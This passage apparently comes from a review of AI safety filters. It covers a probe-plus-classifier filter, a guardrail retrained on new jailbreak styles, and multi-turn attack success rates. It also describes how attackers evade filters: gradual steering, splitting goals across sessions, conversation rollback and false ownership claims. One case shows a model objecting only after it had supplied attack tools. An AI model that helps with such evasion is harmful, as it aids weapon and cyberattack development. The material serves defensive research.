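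The new version evaluates each reply together with the conversation that led to it. This lets the filter recognize a harmless-sounding substitute for a chemical's name if an earlier message explains the substitution. The filter checks the reply as the model writes it, so it can stop an answer partway.

Reading every exchange in this way with a separate language model cost 50 percent more than the old pair of classifiers. Anthropic therefore put a linear probe in front, which reads hidden states that the model computes anyway. In the researchers' example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

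final score = 0.55 · probe + 0.45 · classifier

Both scores are log-odds. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25, so with a threshold of zero the answer would continue. The combination works better than either part alone because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes.

The probe's training deals with a problem that also affects early warning. If a harmless and a harmful exchange begin identically, ordinary training pushes a classifier toward a probability of 50 percent throughout the shared beginning, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each position t in the text a weight:

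w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Here z_t is the probe's log-odds of harm, averaged over 16 tokens. If the values at three positions are −3, −3 and 2, the last position gets about 99 percent of the weight. The probe can therefore score the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless without a penalty, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange adds a large one. This training helps keep false alarms rare, but it also trains the probe to respond to evidence of harm instead of predicting harm before the evidence appears. In the cliff conversation, such a probe would probably not flag the first two turns.

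Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, meaning that it scored real traffic without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, a little below the share of harmless conversations that SafeDream flagged. The complete system flagged 0.05 percent.

The researchers also paid people to attack this system and three earlier ones. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when one method got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's:

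| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both separate models | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with the probe first | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

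The final system's main advantage is that it is cheaper to run. It flags slightly more queries than the two systems before it, and there is limited evidence that it is harder to break. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The three newer systems together provide stronger evidence for judging whole exchanges, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. However, the protected model and some of the questions and rewards changed between tests.

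In about 1,736 hours of work, no one in the paid program found a method that got the final system to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. The testers could change their approach after each failure, so this is evidence about adaptive attackers, level 5 on the scale of novelty. But the result depends on who is trying. No one in the program had succeeded against the third system in the table either, but experts outside the program did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

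The 0.05 percent includes any real attacks, so the false positive rate can't be higher. If 1 query in 10,000 were an attack that this filter covers, the filter would raise at most five false alarms for each attack. Requests for help with such weapons are surely rarer. At one in a million, there could be 500 false alarms per attack. This rate is per query, so the rate per conversation would be higher. SafeDream's benchmark covers 13 kinds of harm, and many more conversations would be borderline for a filter that broad.

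Some groups of users can also face a much higher false-alarm rate than the average. If all the false alarms fell on 1 percent of the traffic, such as questions from biologists, an overall rate of 0.05 percent would mean the filter flagged 5 percent of those questions. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that Claude blocked researchers at the CDC, the US public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak.

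Anthropic has since made false alarms less disruptive for users of one model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers queries that trigger Fable 5's safeguards. The safeguards trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. That limit is 100 times the 0.05 percent above, although the first is a share of sessions and the second a share of queries, and Fable 5's safeguards also cover cybersecurity. An operator can tolerate more false alarms if each one leads to a somewhat weaker answer instead of a refusal.

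### Repairing a filter after it fails

Sangfor, a Chinese security company, sells a guardrail that it updates whenever a new kind of attack gets through. The guardrail is a text classifier with 1.7 billion parameters. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, which Sangfor employees co-wrote, describes the updates between April and June 2026.

The company learns about new jailbreak techniques mainly from people. A security team collects them from customers, its own test attacks, research papers and online forums. For harmful subjects that the guardrail was never trained on, the team also relies mostly on customers, such as a bank that noticed requests for help with gambling. An automatic novelty score supplements these reports:

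s(x) = average of (1 − cosine similarity) between x and its 10 nearest training examples

If the ten similarities average 0.7, the score is 0.3. The system also scores each training example against the others, and it keeps conversations that score higher than 99 percent of those examples. It groups similar conversations, and people examine a group once it has 30 members. Unlike TRIAD, which measures distance from a single average, this score allows for many separate clusters of familiar conversation.

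The score can still miss attacks. A harmful request scores low if it is close to harmless training examples on the same subject. An attack may never form a group of 30 if only a few people use it or if it looks different every time. The researchers also tested AdaptiveGuard, which retrains only when it detects unusual inputs. Two kinds of misinformation never triggered retraining because the messages looked ordinary, and AdaptiveGuard's F1 scores on them were 0.19 and 0.70.

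Once the team has confirmed a failure, it supplies a description and at least 30 examples. For a new technique, language models work out the rules for rewriting a message in that style and apply them to existing requests. These include both harmful and harmless requests, so the guardrail doesn't learn that the style itself is dangerous. For a new subject, the models write harmful requests along with legitimate ones on the same subject, such as requests for advice on avoiding gambling. Each round produces about 4,000 training examples.

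The current guardrail then classifies each example eight times. The system keeps every example that the guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some of the easier ones. In the gambling round, training on the difficult examples alone gave an F1 score of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 8.8 percent. Adding easy examples, mostly of the kind that the guardrail already handled well, raised the F1 score to 0.99 and lowered the false positive rate to 1.5 percent.

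An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's earlier manual process. The 16 to 24 hours are counted from when the team begins to confirm the failure, so they exclude the time when attackers are already using the method and nobody has noticed. The system handled 14 of the 15 new threats in the period without engineers taking over. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and the security team took over.

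The researchers report detailed results for six of the 15 threats. The table gives F1 scores in the order in which the guardrail learned them:

| Threat | Original guardrail | Just before its own update | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
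| Help with gambling | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Role play | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.97 |

After the last update, the guardrail still scored at least 0.96 on all six, and its scores on six general benchmarks had fallen by no more than 0.3 points out of 100. It also scored between 0.92 and 0.97 on published versions of the three jailbreak techniques, which had not come from Sangfor's own traffic. Some of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Before its update on role play, the guardrail already caught 97 percent of the harmful messages in that test but also flagged 67 percent of the harmless ones.

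The middle columns provide a small test of whether updates for past threats prepared the guardrail for later ones. The earlier updates helped little with the five later threats, raising the score by only 0.03 to 0.11, whereas each threat's own update added between 0.11 and 0.74. The comparison is somewhat biased against the guardrail, because Sangfor chose threats that had got past it and so left out any new attack that the earlier updates had prepared it to stop.

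Anthropic has repaired its filters in a similar way. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks one jailbreak technique in over 99 percent of cases. The US government had imposed export controls on the models because of that technique. The 99 percent figure is level 1 evidence, since Anthropic built the classifier after learning of the technique.

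Repairing a filter quickly can prevent more successful attacks than a modest ability to predict them. Suppose a new attack would succeed 100 times a day on an unprepared service. If the operator takes five days to notice it and one more to fix the filter perfectly, the attack succeeds 600 times. A predictive filter that stops 80 percent of these attacks from the first day, and never improves, would let 600 through in 30 days, so the repaired filter does better only if the attack lasts longer than that. However, a repair after the first failure may come too late if a single success could help someone build a biological weapon.

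Sangfor's system could also learn from a predictive detector's alarms, but it currently handles only single requests and single exchanges, which the company says make up the vast majority of its customers' traffic. The system's results therefore provide no evidence about attacks spread over several turns.

### Attacks across turns and sessions

Cisco, a maker of network equipment, has tested how well models resist multi-turn attacks. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, ran 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks on 15 models from five companies. The multi-turn success rate ranged from 7.9 to 88.3 percent. These are the success rates for four of the models:

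| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |

A low success rate for single prompts therefore does not guarantee a low one for conversations. The two columns can't cover exactly the same requests, since each model faced about 2,000 single prompts but fewer than 500 multi-turn attacks. That may explain part of the surprising result for Nova Lite. A setting can matter as much as the choice of model. When the researchers turned on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode, the multi-turn success rate fell from 88.3 to 43.5 percent.

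Conley and Chang tested models without the filters that companies add to their products, so the results show how much a filter would still have to block but don't measure how well any filter does so. A later Cisco test comes closer to ordinary use. According to Constantin, researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation. The 88 percent success rate in the article's headline appears to be the highest figure from the earlier report, which covered many other subjects and found that rate for only one model.

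Anthropic reports results from its own multi-turn test in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. In the test, a simulated user tries to steer the model gradually toward harm. The model did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, and better when it had the safety instructions that Anthropic uses on its website. This test also left out the production filters. The card has no section on jailbreaks that use images, although the model accepts images. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduces the successors, and Fable again has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology.

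The card includes tests of Fable 5.1 with its cybersecurity filters switched on. In one, an automated attacker could send up to 400 requests, learn which ones the filters blocked, and go back to an earlier point in the conversation. Going back is a particular problem for stateful detectors because it removes the failed attempt from the history they use. Fable 5.1 resisted the attacks about as well as Fable 5. In another test, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan tried to get answers to 200 harmful or potentially harmful questions through conversation. It got useful information on two, both of which also had legitimate uses.

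A third test shows that a filter can judge each request correctly and still miss the goal behind them. Testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to write working attacks on known software flaws. They never succeeded with Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, they split the task into requests that Anthropic's rules allow. Four of these sessions produced a working attack, after a less capable model had supplied the critical steps. In one of the four, the testers spread some of the requests over fresh conversations. They left out their real goal because requests that stated it were blocked.

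Criminals already use this approach. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's threat research group, Talos, analyzes records of conversations with AI coding tools that the group recovered from attackers' computers. Some attackers had split risky work across several sessions and files. Others claimed to own the systems they were targeting or said they were taking part in a security competition. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding. In one case, a model began to object only after it had delivered the basic tools for an attack, so the detection lead was negative.

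These records come from people who carelessly left them behind, and they don't show how many attempts the filters stopped. They do show that attackers use separate sessions outside the laboratory. A detector limited to one conversation, such as TRIAD or SafeDream, would process only part of such an attack. Even a company that linked the sessions could not follow an attacker to another service. In one case that Cisco Talos describes, an attacker abandoned a model with safeguards for an uncensored version, which completed the task.
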